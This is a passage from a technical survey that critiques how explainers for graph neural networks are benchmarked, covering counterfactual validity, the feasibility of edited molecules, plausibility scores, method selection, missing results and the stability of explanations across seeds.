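The validity ranking of CF² and CF-GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes reverses between the two studies, and CF² makes five times as many edits in the newer one. The studies use different values of $\alpha$ for CF², but this can't explain why the validity of CF-GNNExplainer, which has no such parameter, rises from 63% to 100%. The base models, test nodes and implementations may all contribute.

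The location of the edits differs too. On Tree-Cycles, Kosan and colleagues found that all of CF-GNNExplainer's deletions belonged to the motif. Villia and colleagues used an easier test, whether a deletion touched the motif, and found that only 59% did. For CF², the share was 75% on the stricter test and 98% on the easier one.

Even within the comparative study, the rows for Tree-Cycles are hard to reconcile. CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 39% of the nodes, with an average probability drop of 0.98 on those nodes, so the base model must have given their predicted classes an average probability of at least 0.98. D4Explainer changed the prediction for every node, with an average drop of only 0.20. Changing the predictions for the same 39% would account for nearly all of that average, so the model would have to have given almost equal probabilities to the classes for all the remaining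 nodes. The two rows more likely come from different nodes or different base models.

De Sanctis and colleagues published a third set of results when they introduced XPlore. They report a validity of 17% for CLEAR on AIDS, close to the 16% in GNNX-BENCH. On the IMDB film networks, however, they report 56% for CLEAR and 51% for CF², compared with 4% and 19% in GNNX-BENCH. On BBBP, they report 21% for D4Explainer, compared with 90% in the comparative study, but their figure for CF² differs from that study's by only three percentage points.

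In their results, CF² and CF-GNNExplainer have the same validity, to the hundredth of a percentage point, on 14 of the 18 datasets. Two different searches are unlikely to match this closely by chance. Both methods may have deleted all or nearly all edges whenever they found no smaller edit that changed the prediction. If the base model assigns edgeless graphs to one of two equally common classes, these deletions would change the prediction for about half the graphs. This fits the shared validity, which is close to 50% on several datasets, including the film networks. Validity without a limit on edits would then mostly measure how the base model classifies an edgeless graph. An average film network has 97 edges, so a budget of five or ten edits would rule out almost all successes of this kind.

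## Whether the edited graph could exist

A limit on the number of edits stops an explainer from deleting every bond in a molecule, but even a single edit can produce a graph that couldn't exist. This matters most to someone who wants to act on the result. Kosan and colleagues treat counterfactuals as recourse, meaning advice on how to get a different outcome. A chemist looking for a harmless version of a compound can't use a graph in which a carbon atom has six bonds. The advice also has to be practical. In the loan example from Zhang and colleagues, Alice needs one more connection, and a link to a peer is more realistic than a link to a billionaire.

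A developer looking for faults in a model can be less strict about feasibility, because an impossible graph still shows how the model responds to an edit. By reporting feasibility next to validity, a benchmark can serve both developers and readers who need graphs that could exist.

### The exemption for factual subgraphs

GNNX-BENCH tests feasibility only for counterfactuals. Kosan and colleagues argue that a factual explanation concerns the actual input and proposes no alternative. That argument is reasonable for the explanation itself, since a chemist who learns that a ring and a nitro group were enough for the prediction has no reason to try to make that fragment.

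Exempting factual explainers from feasibility checks is harder to defend for their scores. The fragment in a sufficiency test and the residual graph in a necessity test need not be possible molecules. Suppose a factual explainer marks the three bonds of a nitro group and a counterfactual explainer deletes the same three. The necessity test and the validity test then use the same graph, but only the counterfactual explainer is judged on whether that graph is feasible. A benchmark could report the share of connected graphs for both explainers. For a factual explainer, a low share would be a reason to distrust the score, but not the explanation.

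### Counting connected molecules

Molecules rarely consist of several separate pieces. Kosan and colleagues therefore compared the number of connected graphs among the counterfactuals with the number they expected from the test set:

| Dataset | Explainer | Expected | Observed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | RCExplainer | 233.05 | 70 | < 0.00001 |
| Mutagenicity | CF² | 206.65 | 0 | < 0.00001 |
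| AIDS | RCExplainer | 17.6 | 8 | < 0.00001 |
| AIDS | CF² | 1.76 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| MUTAG | RCExplainer | 11 | 9 | 0.55 |
| MUTAG | CF² | 4 | 1 | 0.13 |

If only connected counterfactuals counted as successes on the Mutagenicity test set, which has about 434 molecules, RCExplainer's validity would drop from 60% to about 16% and CF²'s from 50% to zero.

The AIDS result for CF² appears to rest on only two counterfactuals. The expected counts are consistent with that number, and with 20 for RCExplainer, given that 88% of the input molecules are connected. The published p-value of 0.0001 matches a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for a sample of two graphs. The probability that two randomly chosen input molecules are both disconnected would be $0.12^2\approx0.014$.

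On MUTAG the differences are not significant, and the samples are too small for the test to detect much. The p-values also match a chi-squared calculation that uses only the connected graphs, since $(11-9)^2/11\approx0.36$ gives 0.55 and $(4-1)^2/4=2.25$ gives 0.13. That would make sense if every input was connected, because the term for disconnected graphs would then divide by zero. If so, the explainers split two and three molecules respectively, and no significance test is needed to establish it. Each counterfactual comes with its own input, so a benchmark can count how many connected inputs an explainer has split.

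Deleting an edge that lies on no cycle always disconnects the graph, because no other route joins its two ends. All three bonds of a nitro group are of this kind, while deleting one bond of a benzene ring leaves the molecule connected.

A connected graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges has $m-n+1$ independent cycles, or about 1.5 for an average Mutagenicity molecule. If each ring has six bonds, roughly nine of the molecule's 31 bonds lie on a ring, so deleting a random bond would leave it connected a little under 30% of the time. RCExplainer, which nearly always deletes one bond, produced 70 connected graphs where 233 were expected, or 30%. On this rough estimate, it splits molecules about as often as random deletion would. CF² deletes almost three bonds on average, and each additional deletion is another chance to split the molecule.

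### What connectedness misses

A connected graph can still break the rules of valency, which limit how many bonds an atom can form. Carbon normally forms four, so adding a bond to a carbon that already has four keeps the molecule connected but makes it chemically impossible. Kosan and colleagues drew the counterfactuals for two MUTAG molecules. CLEAR's counterfactuals broke valency rules for both molecules, and CF²'s did for one. De Sanctis and colleagues illustrate XPlore with a chemically valid edit but warn that the method doesn't guarantee validity, because it uses no domain knowledge.

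An easy partial check of whether an edited molecule could exist is to compare each atom's number of neighbours with the most it can have. Any violation this found would be real, but it would miss some because a double bond adds only one neighbour while using two of the atom's bonds.

The connectedness test can also be too strict. Deleting the three bonds of a nitro group leaves a nitrogen and two oxygens as loose atoms, so the graph fails if the benchmark keeps isolated nodes. A chemist would read the same edit as replacing the group with hydrogen, which gives an ordinary molecule. A better test would remove the loose pieces, fill the open bonds with hydrogen where the dataset includes it, and run the base model again. The prediction may change back once the loose atoms are gone, because the readout in GNNX-BENCH takes the maximum over all nodes, including isolated ones.

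### Three edits preferred to one

Kosan and colleagues consulted chemists, who preferred this CF² edit to RCExplainer's single deletion. The evidence is thin because it comes from conversations with "multiple chemists" about one molecule. Still, it points to a real problem with ranking by size, since the benchmark counts bonds while chemists think in groups of atoms. If we count groups instead, the CF² edit is one replacement, and a deletion that breaks up part of a group may not be a permitted move.

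A benchmark should therefore compare explainers on edit size only after removing impossible graphs, and it should count edits in units that make sense in the domain. Otherwise an explainer can rank higher by editing only part of a chemical group. RCExplainer's smaller average edit size is poor evidence that a chemist could use its edits more readily than CF²'s.

But the chemists were judging the chemistry, not the model, so their preference shouldn't replace the size score. A developer needs to know if one odd deletion is enough to change the prediction.

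### Counterfactual or adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Searching for one is almost the same as searching for a counterfactual, since both involve looking for a small change that alters the prediction. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks on graph networks mostly add edges, while counterfactual explainers mostly delete them, but this difference is only a convention.

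An adversarial example requires the new prediction to be wrong, given the edited graph's true label, while a counterfactual's new prediction can be right or wrong. If a molecule with half a nitro group would still cause mutations, and the model now classifies it as harmless, the edit is both a valid counterfactual and an adversarial example. Feasibility doesn't distinguish the two, because a model can also misclassify a molecule that could exist.

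Validity and size can't distinguish an edit that changes the true class from one that only fools the model, but a known labelling rule sometimes can. On BA-2Motifs, the brute-force search changed the prediction for 40% of the graphs without touching the motif. Unless the edit happened to complete another motif, the true class stayed the same and the model was fooled. On Cora, the label is a paper's subject, which one more citation doesn't change, so any edit that overturns a correct prediction produces an error. Alice's new connection does change the true class, because it satisfies the rule that decides who gets a loan.

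Some scores make explanations even harder to distinguish from attacks. Zhang and colleagues call their success rate a "misclassification rate", although it counts any change from the original prediction. The fidelity score of De Sanctis and colleagues counts inputs that the model classified correctly before the edit but assigns to a different class afterwards. An attacker would count the same cases as successes, so a high score can't show that an edit is more than an attack.

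ATEX-CF deliberately joins the two fields by taking its candidate additions from the attack GOttack. This works well as a search strategy. On Cora, ATEX-CF changed 69% of predictions with GOttack's candidates and 46% with random ones. Its plausibility score was also slightly higher with GOttack's candidates, at 0.72 against 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that the edges an attack adds resemble the counterfactual explanation of the original graph. Their test is weak. Most counterfactual explainers can't return added edges, so the test uses GNNExplainer's factual explanation of the attacked graph instead. The similarity between the attack and the explanation, based on graph embeddings, was 0.80 for the 225 nodes where the attack succeeded and 0.39 for the 55 where it failed. But when an attack succeeds, the added edges produce the new prediction, so a factual explanation of that prediction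 should contain them whether or not the hypothesis is true.

### Scores for plausibility

ATEX-CF's plausibility score simplifies to

$$S=\frac{2}{1+e^{L}},\qquad L=1.5\,D+M$$

where $D$ adds up the relative changes in the nodes' degrees and $M$ the changes in how densely their neighbours connect to each other. An unchanged graph scores 1. With a GCN, ATEX-CF has the highest score on five of six datasets. On Cora it scores 0.75, against 0.64 for CF-GNNExplainer and 0.10 for GOttack.

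ATEX-CF has an advantage here because it minimises $L$ during its search. The attacks also always use all five permitted edits, and $L$ tends to grow with each one. If ATEX-CF made five edits instead of 1.6, with its usual increase in $L$ per edit, its score would fall to about 0.35. When Zhang and colleagues removed the plausibility term from the loss, the score fell only to 0.71, still the highest on Cora. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from making few edits.

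The score also doesn't account for who or what is at the other end of a new edge. Leaving $M$ aside, linking Alice to a peer with three connections scores 0.64, and linking her to someone with 99 scores 0.81. If the billionaire is well connected, the link that Zhang and colleagues call implausible therefore gets the higher score. They acknowledge that such measures can't rule out, for example, a paper citing one published later, and they rely on the final removal of redundant edits to help. But that step keeps every edit the changed prediction depends on, however implausible, and the score was 0.76 without that step and 0.75 with it.

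De Sanctis and colleagues convert the original and edited graphs into vectors with ten embedding methods and average the cosine similarities. They report that XPlore's counterfactuals stay similar to their inputs despite many edits. On AIDS, the edits amount to about 2.4 times the number of structural features in the original molecule, so a high similarity probably means little to a chemist. The score measures closeness to one input, so a molecule with a single impossible bond can still score very high.

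### Staying near the data

An edited graph can also change the prediction merely because it is unlike the graphs in the dataset. De Sanctis and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues observed this with CF-GNNExplainer, whose edited graphs may have no features of the new class. D4Explainer uses diffusion to keep its edited graphs closer to the data.

Later comparisons don't settle whether D4Explainer produces graphs that could exist, because they measure how often it changes the prediction and how many edits it makes. De Sanctis and colleagues found that it changed the prediction for 9.6% of MUTAG molecules and 0.1% of AIDS molecules, and in the comparative study it needed 37 edits on BA-2Motifs. A heavily edited graph may still look like a typical member of the other class, and when the search fails, there is no counterfactual to judge.

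De Sanctis and colleagues compared counterfactuals with real graphs more directly, using a version of Tree-Cycles in which whole graphs either contain cycles or don't. They plotted embeddings of the counterfactuals among those of real graphs. In their examples, XPlore's edited trees fell among the real graphs with cycles, but some of its edits in the other direction fell outside the real trees. RSGG-CE, which learns from a discriminator what real graphs look like, tended to have more trouble turning trees into graphs with cycles. A few plotted examples can't establish a success rate, but they show that both methods sometimes produce counterfactuals unlike the real graphs, and De Sanctis and colleagues say the problem persists.

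Kosan and colleagues suggest adding a graph's likelihood to the explainer's loss, as estimated by a generative model trained on real graphs. This would discourage strange edits in domains without explicit rules, but it wouldn't guarantee that the edited graph is possible. A common molecule with one impossible bond may score higher than a rare molecule that exists. Larger graphs also tend to have lower likelihoods, so a benchmark would have to compare graphs of similar size. And if the explainer and the benchmark used the same generative model, the explainer would have the same advantage that ATEX-CF has on its own score.

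When the rules are known, an explainer can use them directly. Villia and colleagues propose training DR-CFGNN's link predictor with required bonds as positive examples and impossible ones as negative examples. This makes impossible additions less likely but doesn't exclude them, so the finished graph still has to be checked against the rules.

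## Choosing and running explainers under equal conditions

Even with agreed scores and feasibility rules, a ranking depends on which explainers a study includes and how it runs them. An explainer can come first because the study left out a better one, or because the average excluded the cases where it failed.

### Which methods get in

For *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) chose explainers that represent a family of methods, have public code and aren't too slow. They list twelve, but these are ten different methods, because two gradient methods appear twice, once with scores on nodes and once with scores on edges. They ran these on eight architectures, chosen partly for compatibility with the explainers.

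Nerini and colleagues set stricter conditions, requiring each explainer to score both edges and features, work for classification and regression on nodes and on edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. These conditions ruled out PGExplainer, SubgraphX and CLEAR, among others. Gradient methods easily meet the technical conditions, because one can compute a gradient with respect to any input and for any kind of output. Six of the eight remaining explainers pass gradients or relevance scores back through the network. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias. Their own library is proprietary, so outsiders can't simply add the missing methods and rerun the benchmark.

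Kosan and colleagues did the opposite and admitted only perturbation-based methods. The three line-ups of factual explainers barely overlap:

| Explainers | Longa and colleagues | Kosan and colleagues | Nerini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | yes | yes | yes |
| PGExplainer, SubgraphX | yes | yes | no |
| Saliency, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation | yes | no | yes |
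| CAM, Grad-CAM, PGM-Explainer, RG-Explainer | yes | no | no |
| Gem, TAGExplainer, CF², RCExplainer | no | yes | no |
| Input×Gradient, Deconvolution, LRP, GraphMask | no | no | yes |

Of these 18 methods, only GNNExplainer is in all three studies. The two older benchmarks, GraphFramEx and GraphXAI, both include gradient methods. Together they cover only three of the seven factual explainers in GNNX-BENCH (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX). Each study therefore chooses its "best explainer" from a different set of methods.

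*GRETEL* proposes a unified framework for evaluating counterfactual explainers. Its premise is that existing work differs mostly in problem definition, application domain, test data and metrics. Shared software can give every method the same data and metrics. The problem definition is harder to standardise, because a method that only deletes edges solves a different problem from one that also adds them, even on the same graph.

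### Equal sizes and comparable outputs

Kosan and colleagues keep the $k$ highest-scoring edges from each factual method, so every explanation has the same size. This replaces any rule a method normally uses to set the size, such as RCExplainer's cut-off at a weight of 0.5.

To get edge scores from SubgraphX, Kosan and colleagues take its 20 best subgraphs, give each edge one point for every subgraph that contains it, and normalise the totals. This can produce an explanation that SubgraphX never proposed. Suppose that, for the molecule with two nitro groups on a ring, ten of the subgraphs contain the ring and one nitro group, and the other ten contain the ring and the other group. The six ring bonds get 20 points each and the nitro bonds get 10, so an explanation made of the top six edges contains only the ring. If the base model's prediction depends on the presence of a nitro group, all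 20 subgraphs were sufficient, but the converted explanation is not.

Comparing explainers that score edges with explainers that score nodes requires another conversion. Longa and colleagues give each node the average weight of its edges. Rathee and colleagues, in their BAGEL benchmark, split each edge's weight equally between its two endpoints. The soft mask from the earlier example shows how much this matters. Its weights are 0.9 for $v$–$p$, 0.8 for $v$–$q$ and 0.7 for each of the three edges between $q$ and its outer neighbours. If each node adds up its shares under the second rule, the node scores are:

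| Node | Average of its edges | Sum of its half-shares |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| $v$ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| $q$ | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| each outer node | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The same explainer output makes $p$ the most important node under the first rule and $q$ under the second. Adding up shares tends to rank nodes with many edges higher, while averaging can put a node with a single strong edge at the top.

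Evaluators also have to choose a cut-off for soft masks. Rathee and colleagues score the masks at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the five results. Percentages adapt to the size of the graph, but 1% of a 30-atom molecule is less than one atom, so evaluators must decide whether the smallest explanation is one atom or none. Proszewska and Siddharth point out that raw importance values are hard to compare across models, so they apply the same thresholding to every model and compare the resulting subgraphs.

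### The same graphs for every method

Kosan and colleagues split each dataset into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, but their main factual results cover all three parts. The scores for inductive explainers therefore include graphs they were trained on. Scores on the test graphs alone were similar, which suggests that these explainers had not overfitted much.

SubgraphX was too slow to run on the full datasets, so Kosan and colleagues ran it only on the test graphs. On MUTAG, its score is based on about 19 molecules and the other methods' scores on 188, so each molecule affects SubgraphX's score about ten times as much. They warn that this may introduce bias or noise. They could have removed the mismatch by reporting every method, including the transductive ones, on the test graphs in one plot.

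Longa and colleagues compute all their scores on the training set and only for inputs that the base model classifies correctly. They say they use the training set because they need labels, but test graphs have labels too. A base model is usually more confident on graphs it was trained on, so explanations for those graphs may not be typical of explanations for new inputs.

They also discard an explanation if its largest and smallest weights differ by less than 0.001. They do this separately for each explainer, so two explainers' averages can cover different graphs. An explanation that gives every node the same weight gives the user no information, but discarding it spares the explainer a bad score. Equal weights are sometimes correct, as in the B-XAIC tests on molecules that lack the relevant pattern. In either case, a benchmark should report the number of discarded graphs next to the average.

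### Tuning and code

Villia and colleagues retrained every counterfactual explainer, even where published results on the same dataset existed, because their splits differed from the original ones. They mostly kept the recommended settings but adjusted some methods more than others. They used one GIST configuration for all seven graph-classification datasets. For CF², they raised the size penalty $\lambda$ from 20 to 100 on two datasets with more classes. For GCFExplainer, they set a separate step limit for each class (for example, 14,700 and 46,800 on BBBP). They list the final settings but not how many they tried for each method.

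Running every method with its recommended settings favors those whose developers tuned them on data similar to the benchmark's. It would be fairer to try the same number of configurations for each method and choose among them using the same score on the validation graphs. This is particularly important for CF², because a badly chosen $\lambda$ can make it delete nothing.

Different implementations of the same method can also produce different results. For both PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, Kosan and colleagues used the repository of Lars Holdijk's replication of PGExplainer, not the original code. They adapted it, like the code for the other methods, to their own base models. PGExplainer consistently did worse than the other inductive methods on their test graphs. The cause could be the method, the replication, the adaptation or the settings, and the benchmark can't separate these. Running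 the adapted code on a dataset from the original paper first would help narrow down the cause. If it reproduced the published scores, the poor results on new datasets would more likely reflect PGExplainer itself.

### Time, memory and missing results

SubgraphX took about 26.5 hours to explain 435 Mutagenicity graphs, or 219 seconds per graph. That is almost three times as long as its developers reported for molecules. At this speed, explaining all 4,337 graphs would take 11 days.

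Counterfactual explainers differ just as much in running time. On Graph-SST5, a dataset of sentences, Villia and colleagues trained RSGG-CE in 14 seconds and D4Explainer in 110,569 seconds (almost 31 hours). Each explanation then took 0.13 seconds with RSGG-CE and 7.1 seconds with D4Explainer. Training plus explaining all 2,210 test graphs comes to about five minutes for RSGG-CE and 35 hours for D4Explainer.

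A method with slow training can still be the cheaper one if there are enough graphs to explain. With training time $T$ and time per graph $t$, explaining $n$ graphs takes

$$T+n\,t$$

On Graph-SST5, GIST takes 24,098 seconds to train and then 0.24 seconds per graph. CF² is transductive, so it needs no training, but it takes 1.43 seconds per graph. GIST takes less total time after about 20,000 graphs, which is nine times the size of the test set.

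Villia and colleagues list both a training time and a time per graph for CF² and GCFExplainer. For both explainers, the training time is almost exactly 200 times the time per graph on all four synthetic datasets, so the two columns probably describe a single run, once in total and once per graph. Adding the columns is correct for RSGG-CE, but it would count the time for CF² and GCFExplainer twice.

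#### How missing results distort an average

CLEAR ran out of memory on three of the six datasets on which Kosan and colleagues tested it: Mutagenicity, Proteins and ogbg-molhiv. Its decoder returns a probability for every pair of nodes, so its memory use probably grows with the square of the graph's size. The average over the datasets then depends on how one treats the missing results:

| Average validity | RCExplainer | CLEAR |
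|---|---|---|
| Datasets each method completed | 28.5% | 21.7% |
| The three datasets both completed | 32.3% | 21.7% |
| All six, counting a crash as zero | 28.5% | 10.8% |

RCExplainer leads by 7, 11 or 18 percentage points, depending on the row. The first row is biased toward CLEAR, because the three datasets CLEAR couldn't handle were harder on average for RCExplainer. The last row is right for a user who needs explanations for all six datasets on this hardware, but the result might change on a machine with more memory. A benchmark should report the second row together with the number of datasets each method completed.

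Timeouts lowered the validity of Villia and colleagues' brute-force search on real data, where it averaged between 43 and 59 seconds per graph. A search that would have succeeded with more time counts as a failure, so validity depends on the time limit and the computer. A stricter limit could also make the average edit look smaller, because the graphs that time out tend to be those for which no small edit works, and they are left out of the average.

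In Villia and colleagues' node-classification tests, D4Explainer has no results for the citation networks Cora and PubMed, so its results cover only two synthetic graphs. Longa and colleagues avoid such gaps by leaving out methods that are too slow. This makes their tables easier to average, but readers can't tell how a slow method would have done with more time.

### The factual rankings

Under these conditions, Kosan and colleagues compared the sufficiency of factual explainers at different explanation sizes, mostly up to 25 edges. No method led on every dataset. RCExplainer did very well on MUTAG but poorly on IMDB-B and Graph-SST2, and GNNExplainer's results varied widely between datasets. Because these two had the highest sufficiency on average, they recommend RCExplainer for users who need an inductive method and GNNExplainer for users who can run a new optimisation for each input.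 They think RCExplainer generalises well because it learns decision regions shared by many graphs.

Averaging scores over explanation sizes can hide which explainer is best at the size a user needs. If one explainer is best at five edges and another at 25, someone who wants a short explanation should compare scores at five edges. High-scoring explanations also weren't always useful. RCExplainer's explanation of one MUTAG molecule was compact and did well statistically, but Kosan and colleagues write that it lacked meaning for a domain expert.

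Their advice also goes beyond their experiments. They recommend the same two factual explainers for node classification, although they tested factual explainers only on whole graphs. For tasks other than node and graph classification, they suggest TAGExplainer, also without testing it.

#### Pareto dominance

Nerini and colleagues compare explainers on pairs of scores without combining them into one number. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and strictly better on at least one. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto front. In their results for edge classification, for example, where the model assigns a class to an edge, the first score is Pertinence for edges, which compares an explainer's deletion order with random orders.

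| Explainer | Pertinence | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| LRP | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 1.75 |
| GraphMask | 0.31 | 12.43 |

On these rounded figures, Input×Gradient dominates every method except Integrated Gradients. It multiplies each input value by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that value, which takes a single pass through the model. Integrated Gradients stays on the front because its Pertinence is 0.01 higher, although it takes about 37 times as long and the standard deviation is 0.25 for both methods. A method on the front therefore isn't necessarily worth using. Nerini and colleagues also find LRP and Saliency on the front in some comparisons with time, but there they can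 be at most about a hundredth of a second faster than Input×Gradient.

The Pareto front also depends on which explainers are compared. Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation would be on it, with the same scores, if Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients were left out. The front can also include a method that mostly fails. In GNNX-BENCH's counterfactual results on MUTAG, RCExplainer changes 60% of predictions and CF² only 10%, but CF² isn't dominated because its few successes average 1.0 edits, compared with 1.1 for RCExplainer.

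Across their ten tasks, Nerini and colleagues find that Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients score best on both Pertinence and Effective Compactness, the number of changes needed to alter the prediction, except in edge regression, where most methods need about the same number of feature changes. They recommend Input×Gradient as the default. They estimate that Integrated Gradients takes about 100 times as much computation, but the times in their table imply roughly 40 times for three of the four kinds of task.

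The study's conclusions rest on two million explanations of only 1,000 nodes and edges, drawn from five datasets, two of which Nerini and colleagues modified or generated themselves. They explained 100 predictions for each of the ten tasks, with two architectures and eight explainers, which makes 16,000 combinations. Most of the two million explanations must therefore be repeated runs on the same inputs. Repetition makes each measurement more precise, but it doesn't test the explainers on more nodes or edges.

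#### Where the studies disagree

Kosan and colleagues recommend two methods, one of which is GNNExplainer, but in Nerini and colleagues' results its edge rankings are close to random. Three differences between the studies could explain this. Kosan and colleagues tested sufficiency, which GNNExplainer optimises, while Nerini and colleagues tested deletions. Kosan and colleagues also explained predictions for whole graphs, rather than for nodes and edges as Nerini and colleagues did. Finally, Kosan and colleagues' benchmark, GNNX-BENCH, did not include gradient methods.

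GNNX-BENCH's recommendation is best read as a choice among perturbation-based explainers, because it leaves out gradient methods, which do well in other studies that include them. In GraphFramEx, Amara and colleagues found gradient methods better on graphs with a complex structure, although personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how easily a random walk from the explained node reaches them, did best on synthetic graphs. Gradient methods also did best on Agarwal and colleagues' real datasets.

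Adding gradient-based explainers to the comparison would be an easy way to test whether the recommendation still holds. The base models for graph classification in GNNX-BENCH accept a continuous weight on each edge, so one can rank edges by the gradient of the prediction with respect to these weights. One could then run Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients through the same top-$k$ test, on the same graphs, as RCExplainer and GNNExplainer.

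## Stability across seeds, noise and architectures

Kosan and colleagues recommend RCExplainer for high-stakes applications because its explanations stay similar from run to run and when the graph contains noise. They measure similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

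The index $J$ is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If both sets have 10 edges and share $s$ of them, $J=s/(20-s)$. Sharing five edges gives 0.33, and a score of about 0.5 means the sets share six or seven.

### When an explanation should change

If only the explainer's random seed changes, any difference between explanations comes from the explainer. This is a fault even though each explanation may be correct, because someone who runs the explainer once won't know that there are others. For the molecule with two nitro groups, one run might return the first group and the next run the second, giving a Jaccard index of 0.

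A small change to the graph's edges should leave the explanation alone if the model still reaches its prediction in the same way. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, define stability only for small changes that don't affect the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues' stability score in GraphXAI likewise counts only nearby inputs on which the model behaves the same. If the prediction changes, it needs a new explanation. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) makes this point about attacks that alter predictions, since the altered graph may be inherently different. The explanation may also need to change when the prediction doesn't. For example, if deleting one of a molecule's two nitro groups leaves the prediction "mutagenic" in place, an explanation that named the deleted group now has to name the other one.

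The same reasoning applies to node features, except that a small change is harder to define. Shifting a numerical feature slightly shouldn't matter, while turning a nitrogen atom into carbon makes a different molecule.

An explanation may be right to change when the base model changes. On BA-2Motifs, one network appeared to use the motif and another the node degrees, so a good explainer should give different explanations for them. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) uses this idea as a sanity check, in which an explanation fails if it stays the same when the mechanism behind the prediction changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of many models that perform equally well.

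An explainer can also easily achieve high stability by ignoring the model. *GRAFT* (2026), which selects important node features for a whole dataset, includes a baseline that selects features by frequency. The baseline doesn't use the network, so its Jaccard index across seeds is always 1.

### Three seeds and the role of chance

Kosan and colleagues ran five factual explainers with three seeds on the same base model and kept the top 10 edges from each run. The table gives the average Jaccard index over the three pairs of runs. The last column gives the average index for two random 10-edge sets in a graph of the dataset's average size.

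| Dataset | Edges per graph | RCExplainer | TAGExplainer | PGExplainer | CF² | GNNExplainer | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
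| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

RCExplainer is the most stable method on every dataset except Mutagenicity. Its scores for individual pairs of runs range from 0.70 to 0.75 on IMDB-B and from 0.95 to 0.97 on AIDS. Two runs of GNNExplainer share about three of ten edges on IMDB-B and about nine of ten on AIDS.

Three seeds are a small sample, and the three pairs of runs aren't independent, since each run belongs to two of them. TAGExplainer's scores for the three pairs on MUTAG are 0.36, 0.43 and 0.72. The second and third runs agree fairly well, with a score of 0.72, and both lower scores come from pairs that include the first run.

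Chance accounts for part of the difference between datasets. Two random sets of $k$ edges from a graph with $m$ edges share $k^2/m$ edges on average. In a 20-edge graph, two random 10-edge sets share five edges on average and have an average Jaccard index of 0.34. In a 200-edge graph, they share half an edge on average, and the average index is 0.027. Like the chance levels, GNNExplainer's scores fall from the smallest graphs to the largest.

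The true chance levels are probably higher than those in the table, because graphs in a dataset vary in size. If a molecule has 10 edges or fewer, both explanations contain the whole molecule and the index is automatically 1.

When Kosan and colleagues compared explanations for a GCN with those for three other architectures, GNNExplainer and CF² both scored 0.80 on AIDS and 0.28 on Proteins in all three comparisons. On NCI1, both scored between 0.37 and 0.39. Two different methods are unlikely to match this closely unless both are near a floor set by the sizes of the graphs. If so, GNNExplainer's explanations from different seeds, which also score 0.80 on AIDS and 0.28 on Proteins, overlap hardly more than unrelated sets of edges would.

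The results in *Probing GNN Explainers* fit this reading. *Probing GNN Explainers* makes small changes to the input and measures how far the explanations before and after differ, keeping the top 25% of edges in each. If both explanations were random, an edge would be in exactly one of them with probability $2\cdot0.25\cdot0.75=0.375$. On a graph of credit customers, instability is 0.375 for GNNExplainer and 0.376 for random edges.

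A benchmark can correct for chance by computing the expected index $J_0$ from its actual graphs and reporting $(J-J_0)/(1-J_0)$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical explanations. With $J_0 = 0.80$ on AIDS, RCExplainer's 0.96 becomes 0.80. The corrected score is still high, but much of the original score came from chance agreement on small molecules.

#### Different edges, similar sufficiency

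Kosan and colleagues observe that GNNExplainer's explanations change between runs while their quality stays about the same. They conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist, so any single one is incomplete. The molecule with two nitro groups would be an example.

Alternatively, the sufficiency test may be too easy. If most 10-edge subgraphs of a molecule preserve the prediction, two unrelated ones can both pass. If random subgraphs of the same size pass as often as GNNExplainer's, consistent sufficiency scores are not evidence that the model has several good explanations.

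### Restarts that don't settle

Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph and found that the edge rankings from different restarts were often only weakly correlated. Longer optimisation doesn't seem to solve the problem. Their main runs used 100 epochs, but in a separate pilot they could not confirm that the rankings had converged at any training length up to 1,600 epochs.

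Nerini and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They explain the same input repeatedly and compare the full lists of edge scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, after scaling each to length 1:

$$\rho=1-\frac{\lVert\hat s_1-\hat s_2\rVert_2}{2}$$

GNNExplainer's edge stability is between 0.96 and 0.99 across the four kinds of task, and GraphMask's is between 0.80 and 0.89. The other six methods score 1.00 because they involve no randomness.

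Two runs can score 0.96 even when they rank the edges completely differently. Suppose a graph has 20 edges, and the first run gives ten of them a weight of 0.52 and the other ten 0.48. The second run swaps the weights of the two groups. Then $\rho$ is 0.96, although the two top-10 explanations share no edges. The formula compares the sizes of the weights, which are nearly equal here, while a top-$k$ explanation depends only on their order.

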